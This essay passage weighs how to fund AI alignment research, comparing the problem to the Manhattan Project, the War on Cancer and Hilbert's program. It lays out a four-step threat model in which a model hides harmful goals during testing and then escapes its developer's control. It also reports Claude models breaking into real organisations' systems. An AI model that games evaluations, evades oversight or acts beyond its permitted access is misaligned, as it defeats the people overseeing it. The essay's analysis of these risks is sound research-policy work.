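Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of safety measures that cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for state regulation. But it also covers Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, which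 Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. A funder can reasonably expect such a company to use cheap safety methods and some expensive ones, but cannot count on it to give up its lead.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. In his view, they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment to 7%.

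The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because the government that paid for the bomb also controlled its use. The nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons criticises the comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to who has authority over the technology, how safety works in the two fields, and the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI.

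Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on the question of authority. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a released model goes to a great many users, and the harm comes later, from what some of them do with it. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with such threats, whereas most people who ask for a Manhattan Project for AI want to go faster.

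*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more favourable. It reviews 43 scholarly works and finds that nuclear history can inform AI policy even though the technologies differ greatly. The two positions are compatible because most of the lessons it covers concern security, treaties and safety regulation. Nuclear history can be a good precedent for inspecting laboratories without being evidence that a crash programme can solve alignment.

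Alignment has one advantage over climate research because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, whereas countless households and companies have to adopt the results of climate research. However, nearly all of the AI companies would have to cooperate, since one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

### Changing course after a failure

Alignment funders can move money quickly, as ARIA did when it cancelled an £18 million award. But that freedom is useful only if they find out about a mistake in time to correct it. The worry about superintelligence is that the first serious failure could also be the last:

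1. A developer trains a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, and its training leaves it with harmful goals.
2. The model recognises when people are testing it. It behaves well in the tests, because the developer would otherwise retrain it.
3. The developer concludes that the model is safe and gives it important work.
4. The model uses its new access to get beyond the developer's control. People now know what went wrong, but they can no longer retrain the model or switch it off.

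Hubinger therefore thinks developers may need to "one-shot" alignment, or design a training process they can trust without being able to check the result reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky also fears there will not be enough time to learn from mistakes.

Garriga-Alonso disagrees and thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. He doubts that any new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because training one takes a lot of money, models improve fairly slowly while they train, and progress has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, similarly argues that companies can improve their safeguards a little with each model. But he also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

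So far, the record supports Garriga-Alonso's view that people can correct failures, but it is less reassuring about how quickly they notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them on the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It did not notice the fourth, which dated from January, until August, when staff were collecting records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

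Anthropic could study these failures and correct its procedures, which is how trial and error should work. But one incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though, as far as anyone knows, the models were not trying to avoid discovery. Progress may also not stay smooth, as Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that abilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models grow.

### Which precedent fits which view

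Mowshowitz observes that whether Anthropic's approach is good enough depends on how hard alignment is, and the same is true of any funding plan. Olah's Apollo level has two rows here because a problem can require a huge effort whether or not people already know the underlying principle.

| View of alignment | Closest precedent | How to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | HACMS | Short contracts to fix known faults, with skilled attackers testing the results |
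| Apollo, principle known | Manhattan Project | A very large budget, several independent routes and a deadline |
| Apollo, principle missing | War on Cancer | Basic science and better measurements first, with no promised date |
| P versus NP | Strategic Computing | Long grants for a small number of researchers with different ideas |
| Impossible | Hilbert's program | Attempts to prove it impossible, and policies to prevent superintelligence |

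If alignment is like the steam engine, most of the work belongs inside AI companies, which have the models and will find many of the faults anyway. Philanthropists would do more good by paying for independent testing and for methods that companies have little commercial reason to develop. Dickens's objection matters most here, because the plan works only if developers test each model before it is powerful enough to do irreversible harm and are willing to delay its release.

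Besides a difficult goal and a large budget, the Manhattan Project design requires researchers to know which quantities to measure. The project's physicists knew this, but alignment researchers do not yet. A sponsor who built a huge institute now would have to choose its targets from measures like the one that misled observers of Google's training run.

The War on Cancer fits the evidence so far most closely. Alignment researchers can treat some faults in models quite well without understanding why the treatment works, and they do not know which successes will carry over to harder cases. A funder who accepts this comparison should spend heavily on model organisms, tools for seeing what happens inside models, and theories of how training shapes behaviour. Independent reviewers should decide which grants to renew, so that no programme continues just because it already exists. But cancer death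 rates began to fall only 20 years after the National Cancer Act, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution expects superintelligence in two to three years. If he is right, the funder also has a strong reason to support slowing AI development.

If alignment is as hard as P versus NP, researchers are missing an idea, and a bigger budget may only produce more work on the ideas they already have. The Strategic Computing programme spent a billion dollars while its researchers were in that position. Long grants to a few theorists would cost far less. A result that ruled out a popular approach would count as progress.

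If alignment is impossible, the most valuable result would be a convincing demonstration of that. Hilbert had defined his goal exactly, which allowed Gödel to prove that it could not be reached. Without a similarly exact definition of alignment, a funder could keep paying for failed attempts and never learn that none could have worked.
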